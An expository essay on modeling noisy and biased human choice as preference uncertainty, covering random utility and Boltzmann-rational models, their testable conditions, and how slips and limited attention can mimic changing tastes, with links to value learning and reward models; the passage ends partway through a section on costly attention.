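# Modeling human noise and bias as preference uncertainty

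## Noisy choice and the idea of varying preferences

People who face the same options twice often choose differently the second time, and some of their mistakes follow a pattern. Anyone inferring people's preferences from their choices has to deal with this. The usual method in economics and machine learning is to treat the person as a rational chooser whose utilities (numbers for how much the person wants each option) are random or unknown. This method treats inconsistent choices as variation in preferences, or as ignorance about them, rather than as error. Economists use it to estimate how people choose jobs and travel routes, and AI companies use a version of it to train language models on people's judgments.

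Suppose a person chooses between the same two options, A and B, 100 times and picks A 88 times. The person may want A every time and slip on 12 occasions, through inattention or a misplaced hand. Or their taste may change between occasions, so that B really was the better choice on those 12. Or one option may suit them better, but they don't know their own utility well and go by a rough impression, which sometimes favors B. If the 100 choices came from 100 people who chose once each, there may be no inconsistency, because 88 of them may like A, 12 may like B, and each would make the same choice again.

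Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, listed several ways to reconcile inconsistent choices with a theory of rational choice. One is to treat the theory as an account of how people ought to choose and every deviation as an error. Another is to say that the options were different, since a dollar now is not the same as a dollar ten minutes from now. A third is to treat every reversal as indifference, though Davidson and Marschak expected that indifference would then turn up everywhere. They instead took choice frequencies as basic and measured utility from them. On this approach, if a person picks a over b more reliably than c over d, the utility gap between a and b is larger. They recognized that this fails when people always make the same choice. A person will always take six cents over five and a fortune over nothing, but it would be absurd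 to conclude that the two utility gaps are equal.

The choice of reading matters when someone wants to act on it. Suppose an assistant could hand over A instead of B on the 12 occasions. The person would gain every time if choosing B was a slip, but lose every time if their taste had moved to B. If the person is unsure of their own utility, the swap helps only if A is the better option, and some information about A and B might help more than the swap.

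A *menu* is the set of options a person chooses from on one occasion, here A and B. The *choice probability* of an option is the share of occasions on which one person picks it from a given menu, or the share of a population who do. *Noise* is unsystematic variation in choice that does not reflect what the person wants, such as the 12 slips. *Bias* is a systematic departure from what the person wants, in a predictable direction. Temptation is a standard example. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) describes people who act against what they would want upon reflection. If A is a cigarette and the person is trying to quit, the mistakes are the 88 choices of A rather than the 12 choices of B.

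*Preference uncertainty* means treating utilities as random or unknown, and the term covers four situations. A person's utilities may vary from one occasion to the next. Utilities may also vary between people, and stable differences are called *heterogeneity*. The chooser may not know their own utilities. Or the observer may not know them, which is nearly always true to some degree.

These are easy to confuse, and confusing them can lead to errors. Suppose an observer is 88% sure that a person prefers A, and assumes that the preference is fixed and the person never errs. Over 100 choices, the observer should expect either 100 choices of A or 100 of B, never a split of 88 and 12. The observer's ignorance cannot make a single person choose inconsistently, so if the choices do split, something about the person must vary. More data also reduces the observer's ignorance, but it does not stop a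 person's taste from changing from day to day.

### The random utility model and the Boltzmann rule

A *random utility model* puts varying preferences into symbols. Let M be the menu and let μ be a probability distribution over utility functions. On each occasion a utility function u comes up at random from μ, and the person picks the option that u ranks highest:

P(a | M) = Pr[ u(a) > u(b) for every other option b in M ]

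Ties have probability zero. The distribution μ must be the same for every menu, so some patterns of choice fit no random utility model. If μ could differ between menus, the model could reproduce any pattern.

The formula does not specify whose utilities vary. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, describes the model as drawing a "choice type" from an arbitrary but fixed distribution and then making that type's choices, and notes that the randomness may lie within one individual or reflect differences among the people in a survey. Many economists interpret the model as describing a population. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) suggests that this is why they regard it as rational, since every member of society chooses consistently and only the selection of the person is random. Applied to a single person, the same model may be permissive enough to include imperfect reasoning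 as well. Some theorists do apply it this way. In the random preference theory of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, which Braga discusses in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, each individual has a set of preference orderings, and each decision follows one drawn at random.

The other common starting point looks quite different. A *Boltzmann-rational* person has one fixed value v for each option and chooses option a with probability

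P(a | M) = exp(β·v(a)) / Σ exp(β·v(b)), where the sum runs over every option b in M.

Economists call this rule logit, and machine-learning researchers often call it softmax. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the person favors better options. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the person picks the best one almost every time. The rule can be read as describing a person with stable preferences who makes errors, more often when they lose little utility than when they lose a lot. It is also a random utility model, which can be proved in a few lines.

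Start from the fixed values and add a random term to each, so that u(a) = v(a) + ε(a)/β. Let the terms ε be independent, and let each follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability that ε falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write d = β·(v(A) − v(B)). The person then picks A whenever ε(B) is less than ε(A) + d. If ε(A) equals x, the chance of that is exp(−e^(−(x+d))). To get the overall probability, average this over all values of x, using the Gumbel density e^(−x)·exp(−e^(−x)) as the weight:

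P(A) = ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)·(1 + e^(−d))) dx

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into that of exp(−t·(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is the logistic curve, so the difference between two Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) lists this as one of two properties that make the Gumbel useful. With a utility gap of 2 and β = 1, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 1/1.135 = 0.88, which matches the person who picks A 88 times out of 100. A gap of 1 with β = 2 gives the same probability, because only the product of β and the gap matters. For a menu with more options, the same substitution gives the full Boltzmann rule.

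Modelers use the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience. Normally distributed terms would seem more natural, but as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they give no such simple formula, and the computation becomes heavy. There is one argument from behavior, which Yellott (1977) gave in a paper on choice models and the double exponential distribution (another name for the Gumbel). He imagined offering a person coffee, tea or milk, and then a tray with several identical cups of each. The chance of ending up with coffee should presumably be the same in both cases. Among models that add independent random terms of one common shape to fixed values, only the Gumbel version guarantees this. But Yellott also proved that singling out the Gumbel distribution requires menus of three options, since other distributions give exactly the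 same probabilities for pairs.

### Error or taste

The formula and the 0.88 are the same whatever ε stands for. Some authors call ε error, in which case v is what the person wants and the 12 choices of B are noise. Other authors call it taste, in which case v is only the steady part of what the person wants, and the person wanted B on the 12 occasions they chose it.

The two research traditions that use the rule most explain it differently. In the economic models of sequential choice that Rawat and Rust survey, ε is a shock to preference that the person sees and the observer does not. Every choice is therefore optimal and looks random only to the observer. Machine-learning researchers usually derive the rule by assuming that the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the choice probabilities are spread, so the person likes to randomize. Rawat and Rust show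 that the choice probabilities are the same under both explanations, though they find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behavior.

One can also interpret the entropy as the analyst's uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the entropy bonus is equivalent to choosing the most evenly spread distribution of behavior that matches certain facts about the data. An observer who wants to assume as little as possible can choose this distribution without claiming anything about what goes on in the person's head.

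A person who is unsure of their own utility can produce the same pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust cite a model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which learning how good each option is takes effort or attention, measured using entropy. The person's best plan is to learn a little and accept some wrong picks, and the resulting choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule (in its plain form when the options look equally good beforehand). In this model, the 12 choices of B are mistakes about value, but the person made them while using their attention as well as they could.

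So a good fit of the Boltzmann rule to the 88 choices supports none of these accounts over the others.

### From Thurstone to reward models

The ambiguity has existed since the model was introduced. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces an inner response that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever specimen produces the stronger response at that moment. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens, so the full law includes a correlation between the two responses.

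Case I of the law covers one observer who judges the same pair many times, say on 100 occasions, and Case II covers a group of people, say 100, who each judge it once. Thurstone thought it was safe in practice to extend the law from one observer to a group, provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about the specimens. If 88 people like A and 12 like B, the safety of that extension depends on whether the group is split in this way.

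Thurstone used normal distributions. If a person picks A over B 88 times out of 100, the simplest version of his law places A about 1.66 standard deviations above B, while the Gumbel version gives about 1.56. R. Duncan Luce noticed in 1959 how close the two versions are for choices between pairs. Luce had started from a condition on the choice probabilities, without assuming any inner process behind them. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) restates his condition that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. In the example, adding C may take choices from both A and B, but the odds between them must stay at 88 to 12. The Boltzmann rule satisfies this condition, and any strictly positive choice probabilities that satisfy it fit the rule. Yellott remarks that Thurstone would in effect have discovered Luce's condition if he had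 tried the Gumbel distribution instead of the normal one.

Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959, printed in 1960) brought the idea of randomly drawn preference orderings into economics. Daniel McFadden made logit a practical statistical method in work published in 1974, and later, in Access Magazine, traced the choice probabilities to a "distribution of tastes". In 1987 John Rust extended the method to sequences of decisions, in which each choice affects later options.

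Machine-learning researchers arrived at nearly the same equations through work in robotics. They were studying *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a *reward function* from an agent's observed behavior in a sequential task. A reward function assigns numbers to states and actions to represent what the agent wants. Brian Ziebart and colleagues published the maximum-entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2008.

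The 1952 *Bradley-Terry model* is the two-option case of the Boltzmann rule. Developers of language models now use it to learn from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, so that the probability of preferring response y to response z is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))). If 88 of 100 raters prefer y, the fitted scores differ by about 2, the same gap as before. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) identifies this model as the economists' binary logit and traces a line from McFadden through Rust and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to direct preference optimization. This last method, introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

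Pooling comparisons from many people into one score per response treats the raters as interchangeable. Differences between raters and mistakes by a single rater therefore appear in the data in the same form.

### What a value learner has to assume

A reward model is one kind of *value learner*, a system that infers what people want from their behavior or feedback. Rawat and Rust describe a very large one for Google Maps, which used a 360-million-parameter model to estimate travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Value learners can also use very slight evidence. Milli points out that pushing a robot away, switching it off in a panic, and leaving shoes lined up by the door all reveal something about what a person wants.

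In every case the learner needs a model of how people's wants lead to their actions, and what it infers from the 88 choices depends on that model. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 will infer that A is better than B by 2 units. A learner that assumes a fixed preference and no errors cannot explain the data, since no such person would choose both options. A learner built to expect temptation might infer that the person wants B.

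A system could avoid the issue by copying the person and picking A 88 times in 100. This approach, called imitation learning, needs no assumption about rationality, but it reproduces the person's slips and gives little guidance about menus unlike any the person has faced. To go beyond copying, the learner must separate what the person wants from how the person chooses. If its model of how the person chooses is wrong, the model is *misspecified*, and the learner can predict the choices between A and B perfectly and still be wrong about which one the person would be glad to have.

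Whether it is sound to recast noise and bias as preference uncertainty depends partly on which kinds of mistake a random utility model can reproduce exactly, and on whether real people's choices stay within that range. Even a model that matches every choice probability may lose something, because it can still represent a slip as something the person wanted. It is also unclear whether more choices, different menus or some other kind of evidence could show that the person who picked B on 12 occasions was mistaken rather than wanting B.

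## Which choices a person with random preferences could make

A random utility model can match any choice frequencies between two options. If a person picks A over B 88 times in 100, the model fits when A has the higher utility under 88 percent of the utility functions. The model can fail to fit when the person also chooses from overlapping menus, because a single distribution of utilities must then account for all the choices.

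Only the ranking of the options matters for choice, so with three options x, y and z the model comes down to the probabilities of six rankings. In this example, xyz means that x is best and z is worst:

| Ranking | xyz | xzy | yxz | yzx | zxy | zyx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .3 | .1 | .2 | .1 | .2 | .1 |

The person picks x from the menu of x and y whenever x ranks above y, which has probability .3 + .1 + .2 = .6. They also pick x over z with probability .6. They pick x from all three options only when it ranks first, which has probability .3 + .1 = .4.

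An observer who knows only these three choice probabilities can work out how often x ranks last. The observer starts with 1 and subtracts .6 for the rankings that put x above y and .6 for those that put x above z. This subtracts the rankings with x above both y and z twice, so the observer adds their probability back once, which gives 1 − .6 − .6 + .4 = .2. This matches the table, where yzx and zyx have probability .1 each.

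### The Block-Marschak sums

Block and Marschak defined a sum of this kind for every option and every menu that contains it. For option x and menu A, the sum is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^k · P(x | B)

where B runs over every menu that contains all of A, and k is the number of options in B that are not in A. If the choices come from a random utility model, q(x, A) is the probability that x ranks below every option outside A and above every other option in A. The four sums for x in the example are:

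| Menu A | Sum for x | Value | Rankings it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | P(x from all three) | .4 | x first |
| x, y | .6 − .4 | .2 | zxy |
| x, z | .6 − .4 | .2 | yxz |
| x alone | 1 − .6 − .6 + .4 | .2 | x last |

In a random utility model, each Block-Marschak sum is a probability, so none can be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978. If none of the sums is negative for the full collection of menus, some random utility model produces the choice probabilities. *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models* (Turansick, 2025) restates the theorem and builds a statistical test on it.

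When the sums pass, we can build a distribution that fits by filling in the rankings from the top. In the example, x ranks first with probability .4. For the menu of y and z, the sums are .3 for y and .1 for z, so when x is first, y should come second three times as often as z. That gives .3 for xyz and .1 for xzy, as in the original table. The same procedure works for any number of options, though with four or more, other distributions may fit too.

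If x's share of the three-way choices rises from .4 to .65 and the pairwise shares stay the same, no distribution of rankings fits the numbers. Every ranking that puts x first also puts x above y, so x cannot be first in 65 percent of draws and above y in only 60 percent. The sum for x at the menu of x and y, which would have to be the probability of the ranking zxy, is .6 − .65 = −.05. The sum for x ranking last is still positive, at .45, so checking only that sum would miss the problem.

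### Weighted averages of consistent choosers

Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found an equivalent condition, which is easier to understand as geometry. The probabilities of each option in each menu form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A person who always follows one ranking gives a list of zeros and ones, and someone who draws rankings at random gives a weighted average of such lists. The points that random utility models can produce therefore form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the fixed rankings. When all menus are available, the Block-Marschak sums describe the faces, since each sum is zero on one face and negative beyond it.

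McFadden and Richter's condition applies to every finite list of events of the form "the person picks this option from this menu", with repeats allowed. The observed probabilities of the events must not add up to more than the largest number of events on the list that a single ranking could make true. For example, no single ranking can produce both "x from all three" and "y from x and y", so the limit for that list is 1. In the altered example, the probabilities of these events are .65 and .4, which add up to 1.05, which is over the limit.

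The condition is necessary because an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. It is also sufficient because a plane can separate any point outside the solid from the solid, and Stoye shows in a short proof that the plane's coefficients can always be turned into a list of events. Some coefficients may be negative, but the probabilities in each menu add up to 1, so adding a large enough constant to every coefficient removes the negative values without changing which points the plane separates.

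The two conditions suit different data. Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities from every menu, and Turansick notes that applying it to pairs alone gives inequalities with no empirical content. McFadden and Richter's condition works for any collection of menus, but there are infinitely many lists to check. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out that many of the lists are redundant, and Stoye observes that checking a finite set would be enough, although finding that set usually takes too much computation. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings but only 5,120 Block-Marschak sums. Turansick's test therefore uses the sums, treating the choice probabilities from missing menus as unknowns and looking for values that make all the sums nonnegative.

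### Regularity

*Regularity* means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. The altered example violates it, because adding z raises the probability of choosing x from .6 to .65. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, since an option that is best in a large menu is also best in any smaller menu that contains it. Decoy experiments test regularity by adding an inferior option to make a similar one more attractive.

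Economists often justify regularity by its similarity to a requirement for consistent choice without randomness, that a person who picks x from a menu still picks it after other options are removed. Caliari and Petri (2025) argue in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* that regularity still lacks a convincing behavioral interpretation, although it is perhaps the best-known property in the field.

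With three options, regularity is enough to guarantee a random utility model. Each ranking's probability is then an option's share in a pair minus its share among all three, such as .6 − .4 for zxy, and regularity ensures that none of these six differences is negative. With four options, a person's choices can satisfy regularity and still fit no random utility model. For example, a person might split every pair evenly and pick each of w, x, y and z a quarter of the time from the full menu. From x, y and z, the person picks x with probability .4 and the others with probability .3 each. From w, x and y, the person also picks x with probability .4 and the others with probability .3 each. In the other two menus of three, the shares are equal.

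Adding an option never raises any share here, so regularity holds. But adding z to the menu of x and y lowers x's share from .5 to .4, and adding w does the same. In a random utility model, this means x beats y but loses to z in .1 of all draws, and likewise for w. Adding both can therefore lower x's share by at most .2, to .3. The person picks x from the full menu only .25 of the time, so no distribution of rankings fits. McClellon (2015) studies choices of this kind in *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*. They fit a looser model, in which the weight on two groups of preferences together need not equal the sum of their separate weights.

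### Cycles and transitivity

Many experiments offer only pairs, where regularity has nothing to compare. It still has an indirect consequence. Suppose the same person were to choose from x, y and z together. The three shares would add up to 1, and by regularity x's share would be no higher than its share against z, y's no higher than its share against x, and z's no higher than its share against y. Those three pair probabilities must therefore add up to at least 1, so the three opposite ones add up to at most 2:

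P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

This is the *triangle inequality*. It also follows from the rankings, since no ranking can put x above y, y above z and z above x. Caliari and Petri cite Sprumont's 2022 proof of a converse, that any pair probabilities satisfying the inequality are compatible with regular choices from larger menus. With up to five options, pair probabilities that satisfy the inequality for every three options also fit a random utility model. With more than five, they must meet further conditions.

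The inequality still allows cycles. Suppose a person draws the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy with probability 1/3 each. They then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x with probability 2/3 each, even though every ranking they draw is consistent. These three probabilities sum to exactly 2. This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, with one person's changing preferences in place of the voters.

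Economists and psychologists use three conditions to exclude such cycles. Each applies when a person chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires the person to choose x over z at least half the time too. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires the rate of choosing x over z to be at least the smaller of the other two rates, and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the larger. The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one.

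Moderate transitivity also implies the triangle inequality. If a person picks x over y with probability .8 and y over z with probability .7, moderate transitivity means they pick z over x with probability at most .3. The three probabilities then sum to at most 1.8, which is below the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality don't imply each other. The cycle above satisfies the triangle inequality but not weak transitivity. If a person picks x over y and y over z nine times in ten but splits x and z evenly, weak transitivity holds, but the triangle inequality fails because the sum is 2.3.

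Boltzmann-rational choices satisfy even the strong condition, which reasonable people may violate. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* repeats an example by the psychologist Amos Tversky. A New Yorker torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome decides by tossing a coin. A one-dollar discount makes the Paris trip certainly better than the same trip at full price, but the traveler would still toss a coin between discounted Paris and Rome. Strong transitivity would require the traveler to choose discounted Paris over Rome every time. A random utility model can fit these choices if both Paris trips rank above Rome in half the draws and below it in the other half, with the discounted trip always ranked above the full-price one. The Boltzmann rule cannot fit them, because if the discount added enough utility to decide between the two Paris trips, it would also decide between Paris and Rome.

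*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a class of models that can come close to this behavior. The choice probability in these models depends on the utility difference divided by a measure of how different the two options are. A dollar can then almost settle the choice between two nearly identical trips while barely changing the odds between trips to two different cities. The odds must change at least slightly, because if both Paris trips tied exactly with Rome, all three trips would have the same utility and the two Paris trips would also tie with each other. The paper proves that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of the class, which includes several standard models, such as nested logit (logit with similar options grouped together).

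### When preferences may depend on the menu

None of these restrictions apply if each menu can have its own distribution. For each menu, we can give the utility functions that rank an option highest a total probability equal to that option's observed share. In the altered example, x ranks first in 60 percent of draws when the menu is x and y, and in 65 percent when z is added. Separate distributions can also fit a person who always picks x over y, y over z and z over x.

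Describing the options more finely has the same effect. The economists Cheung and Masatlioglu mention meat labeled "25% fat" or "75% lean". If these count as different goods, a shopper who buys the meat only when it is labeled "75% lean" has bought one good and declined another. The same difficulty arises with Davidson and Marschak's example of a dollar now and a dollar ten minutes from now. If every change of menu or wording creates new options, no two choices can be compared, so none can be inconsistent. The claim that biases are really varying preferences is then true of all possible behavior, so observing a particular bias doesn't support it.

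The claim again rules out some choices if wording can affect utility only in a limited way. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025), the products on offer stay the same, but a seller can frame some of them, for example with a "best seller" banner. Framing can raise a product's utility, by an amount that varies between people, but it cannot lower it or change the utility of any other product. A person who buys an unframed product while a rival has a banner must therefore still buy it when the banner comes down. With two products, there are four ways to place the banners and 16 possible patterns of choice for one person, but only 6 of those patterns fit the model.

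The restriction is less obvious for populations. Cheung and Masatlioglu imagine that 70 percent of people buy product a when nothing has a banner, 45 percent when only b or only c has one, and 10 percent when both do. Random preferences can't produce these percentages, although they look like the result of banners attracting some people and not others. A banner on b draws away 25 percent of people, and so does a banner on c, so together they can draw away at most 50 percent. At least 20 percent should therefore still buy a, by the same reasoning as in the four-option example.

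A model can also keep the possible preferences fixed and let their probabilities depend on the menu. *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) allows only two utility functions. If their probabilities may change with the menu, the model can accommodate prominent violations of regularity, including the attraction effect that decoy experiments look for. It still implies that a person never picks more than two different options from the same menu, and that each is the best under one of the two utility functions. A decoy's influence could be a change in preference or a mistake, depending on why the menu changes the probabilities.

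### Restrictions on the preferences themselves

A random utility model is also easier to refute if it allows only certain kinds of preference. *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) considers lotteries and assumes that the person always maximizes expected utility, which is the average utility of a lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The utilities of the prizes may still vary at random from one choice to the next.

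Suppose the menu contains a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome and a coin toss between the two. The value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of the trips, so it can never be the single best option. A person with random expected utility never picks it, however much their taste in cities changes. An unrestricted random utility model could give the coin toss any probability of being chosen, because it also allows rankings that put the coin toss first.

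Gul and Pesendorfer call this condition *extremeness*: a lottery has choice probability zero unless it is an extreme point of the menu, meaning that it is not a mixture of the others. They also require *linearity*, under which replacing every option with an even chance of that option or the same fixed prize should not change the choice probabilities. The other two conditions in *Random Expected Utility* are regularity and mixture continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in choice probability as the proportions in a blend of menus change gradually. Choices among lotteries come from random expected utility if and only if all four conditions hold. The more complicated Block-Marschak inequalities follow from these four, so they are not listed separately.

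The extra restrictions in random expected utility limit which mistakes can be recast as varying preferences. If a person sometimes picks the coin toss through inattention, the theory cannot describe that choice as a momentary taste.

### Whether fitting the model makes a person rational

In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Efe Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid object to calling a person rational just because their choices fit a random utility model. They describe a politician who acts as a firm republican or as a socialist with equal probability each time an issue comes up. One day the politician wants to outlaw all abortions, and the next day to fund abortion clinics from the federal budget. A model with two utility functions fits this behavior perfectly. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider it irrational to take opposite positions on the same issue, whereas holding republican views on half the issues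 and socialist views on the others would be unusual but consistent.

A proposed ordering separates such cases using a test with a threshold λ between 0 and 1. In each menu, the test keeps every option whose choice probability is at least λ times that of the most popular option, and ignores the rest as possible slips. A person passes at that threshold if one transitive preference could explain the remaining options in all the menus. The preference may leave some options unranked against each other, as with Paris and Rome. One person is at least as rational as another if the first passes at every threshold where the second does. The share of thresholds at which a person passes also gives an index from 0 to 1.

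The politician chooses among three policies: a republican one, a socialist one and a compromise that each ideology ranks second. The politician picks each policy half the time when offered any two, but never picks the compromise when offered all three. No single preference can make the compromise acceptable against each of the other policies but unacceptable when both are available, so the politician fails at every threshold and scores 0 on the index. If one ideology governed 88 percent of the choices and the other 12 percent, the politician would fail only at thresholds up to .12/.88, or about .14, and would score .86. Boltzmann-rational choosers always score 1. Some people whose choices fit no random utility model also score 1, such as certain choosers who discard clearly inferior options and then apply the Boltzmann rule to the rest.

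Ok and Tserenjigmid also applied the ordering to real choices. They pooled the 8 subjects of an experiment that Tversky published in 1969 with 18 from a later replication. Each subject chose between all pairs of five gambles, 20 times per pair. Pair choices among five options fit a random utility model exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequality, and the choices of 16 of the 26 subjects did. Four of those 16 subjects violated weak stochastic transitivity, so the choices they made most often formed a cycle.

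The analysis treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. With 20 repetitions, a person who is truly indifferent will often pick one gamble 12 times and the other 8, so chance could produce some of these cycles. Chance is a less likely explanation for one of the four subjects, because Tversky had found that this subject violated weak transitivity even after allowing for sampling error.

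The psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) interpret such a cycle differently from Ok and Tserenjigmid. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, they attribute all the variation in a person's choices to changing preferences, each of which is transitive. Five gambles allow 1,024 patterns of pair choices, and 120 of these match a ranking of the gambles. A person whose choices always follow one of the 120 has transitive preferences on every occasion, even if the totals across occasions form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive preferences. They have a good case if transitivity is about what a person wants at one moment. But acting on the politician's behalf tomorrow requires preferences that last longer than a moment, and the politician may have none even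 if the model fits their choices.

A common reply to Ok and Tserenjigmid is that economists meant the random utility model to describe populations. A population split evenly between consistent republicans and consistent socialists would produce the politician's choice probabilities. Ok and Tserenjigmid accept this and apply their ordering only to individuals. The reply is less accurate as history, since *Probabilising the consumer* describes how economists in the 1950s, including Marschak, represented the individual consumer as probabilistic, well before McFadden's logit model of the 1970s.

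Even for a population, a good fit does not show that the members are rational. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) gives an example with two populations of restaurant diners. In the first, half prefer chicken to steak, half prefer steak to chicken, and all like frogs' legs least. In the second, everyone still avoids frogs' legs, but half the diners pick chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, and steak when it also has frogs' legs. The other half do the opposite. The switches cancel out, so every choice probability is the same as in the first population, although no diner in the second has a consistent preference over the three dishes.

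The exact cancellation depends on the even split. Suppose 51 percent of diners pick chicken and 49 percent pick steak from each menu that includes steak. At least 2 percent must then consistently prefer chicken to steak, but the other 98 percent may still be switchers. Caliari and Petri prove that almost every random utility model allows some share of inconsistent choosers, including any model that gives every option a positive choice probability. The Boltzmann rule does this, so a population can follow it exactly even if some of its members have no consistent preferences.

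## Mistakes that produce the same choices as changing preferences

One person's mistakes can be as hard to detect as inconsistent members of a population. A random utility model fits the person's choices whenever a mistake amounts to choosing as if they had a different utility function, and this happens equally often on every menu. Some kinds of mistake always meet this condition, and others meet it only in special cases. Even when the model fits exactly, the person may never have had the utility functions that stand in for their mistakes.

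### Slips

Suppose a person prefers $10 to $5 but chooses without looking on 10 percent of occasions. When they don't look, they are equally likely to pick each option, so they take the $5 on 5 percent of all occasions. If ε is the slip rate and the menu M has n options, then

P(a | M) = 1 − ε + ε/n for the best option in M, and ε/n for every other option.

A random utility model gives the same choice probabilities as random slips on every menu. In this model, the person's true ranking governs 90 percent of choices, and the other 10 percent follow rankings drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Each of the n options on a menu has a 1/n chance of ranking highest in such a draw, the same as its chance of being picked in a slip. But the model implies that the person prefers less money to more on 5 percent of occasions.

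The apparent value of a menu depends on whether the person's choices reflect slips or changing tastes. If the person sometimes takes the $5 by mistake, adding it to a menu that held only the $10 lowers their average take from $10 to $9.75. If their taste changes, the extra option can only help, because they take it only when they want it. The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity. With β = 1 and values of 2 for A and 0 for B, adding B to a menu that held only A lowers the person's average value by .24 if the random terms are errors, but raises it by .13 if they are tastes.

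The translation stops working if the slip rate rises steeply with the size of the menu. A person might always choose correctly between two options but feel overwhelmed by three and pick at random. Adding a third option then raises the worse option's share of choices from zero to a third, which violates regularity. Caliari and Petri discuss a 2016 model by Mira Frick in which people become worse at telling options apart as menus grow. They treat this and limited attention as the two well-known causes of *choice overload*, which they define as violations of regularity that leave the chooser worse off.

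### Overlooked options

In the model of Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, a person has a fixed ranking but may fail to notice some of the options. They notice each option a with probability γ(a), independently of the others, and pick the best one they noticed. If they notice nothing, they leave with nothing. They therefore choose a when they notice it and overlook everything better:

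P(a | M) = γ(a) · Π (1 − γ(b)), where the product runs over every option b in M that the person prefers to a.

Suppose a shopper prefers brand A to brand B but notices A on 40 percent of visits and B on 90 percent. They buy A on 40 percent of visits, B on .9 × .6 = 54 percent, and nothing on the remaining 6 percent. They buy B more often, even though they choose A whenever they notice both. A value learner that assumed a Boltzmann-rational shopper with β = 1 would infer that B's utility is higher by ln(.54/.40), or .30.

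These choices always fit a random utility model. In the model, an option has its true utility on visits when the shopper notices it, and a utility below that of buying nothing on other visits. The chance of each utility is the same on every menu, as the model requires. But this treats an unnoticed jar of A as one the shopper would rather not buy. If the store moved A to eye level and sales rose, the shopper's taste would seem to have changed.

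An analyst who assumes that the shopper picks the best option they notice can recover the true ranking. Removing A from the shelf raises B's share from 54 to 90 percent, while removing B leaves A's share at 40 percent. Under this assumption, removing an option raises another's share only if the removed option is better, so A must be better than B. Manzini and Mariotti prove that the choice probabilities determine both the ranking and the chance of noticing each option. The conclusion still depends on the assumption, because the same percentages fit a shopper who notices everything but does not want A on 60 percent of visits.

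An option may also affect whether the person notices other options. In the *logit attention* model of Brady and Rehbeck, every set of options has a fixed weight, and the person considers a set with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets in the menu. Suppose the set with only y has weight 6, the set with only x has weight 4, the set with x and z has weight 10, and the other sets have negligible weight. From x and y, the person picks x 40 percent of the time. Adding z raises the total weight from 10 to 20. If the person prefers x to z, they now pick x 70 percent of the time, because z has drawn their attention to x.

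No random utility model allows this increase. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) ran a large online experiment and rejected random utility, but not logit attention with varied preferences. They also point out that none of the attention models they studied can describe people who walk away more often when the menu is larger.

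### Costly attention

People sometimes overlook things because looking takes effort. In the attention model from *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015), a person can ask any question about the options before picking the one that looks best. Asking takes effort equal to λ times the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of their uncertainty about the options' values. This effort is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions they would expect to need.

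Let v be the list of true values and let P₀(a) be the person's overall chance of choosing a, averaged over all the lists they consider possible. The best plan is then

P(a | v) = P₀(a)·exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b)·exp(v(b)/λ).

The formula comes from weighing value against a penalty for using information. If the person shifts a little probability toward a when the values are v, they gain v(a) and incur a penalty of λ·log(P(a | v)/P₀(a)), per unit of probability shifted. Under the best plan, the gain minus the penalty must be the same for every option they use, since otherwise they could do better by shifting probability toward the options where it is higher. Solving for P(a | v) gives the formula.

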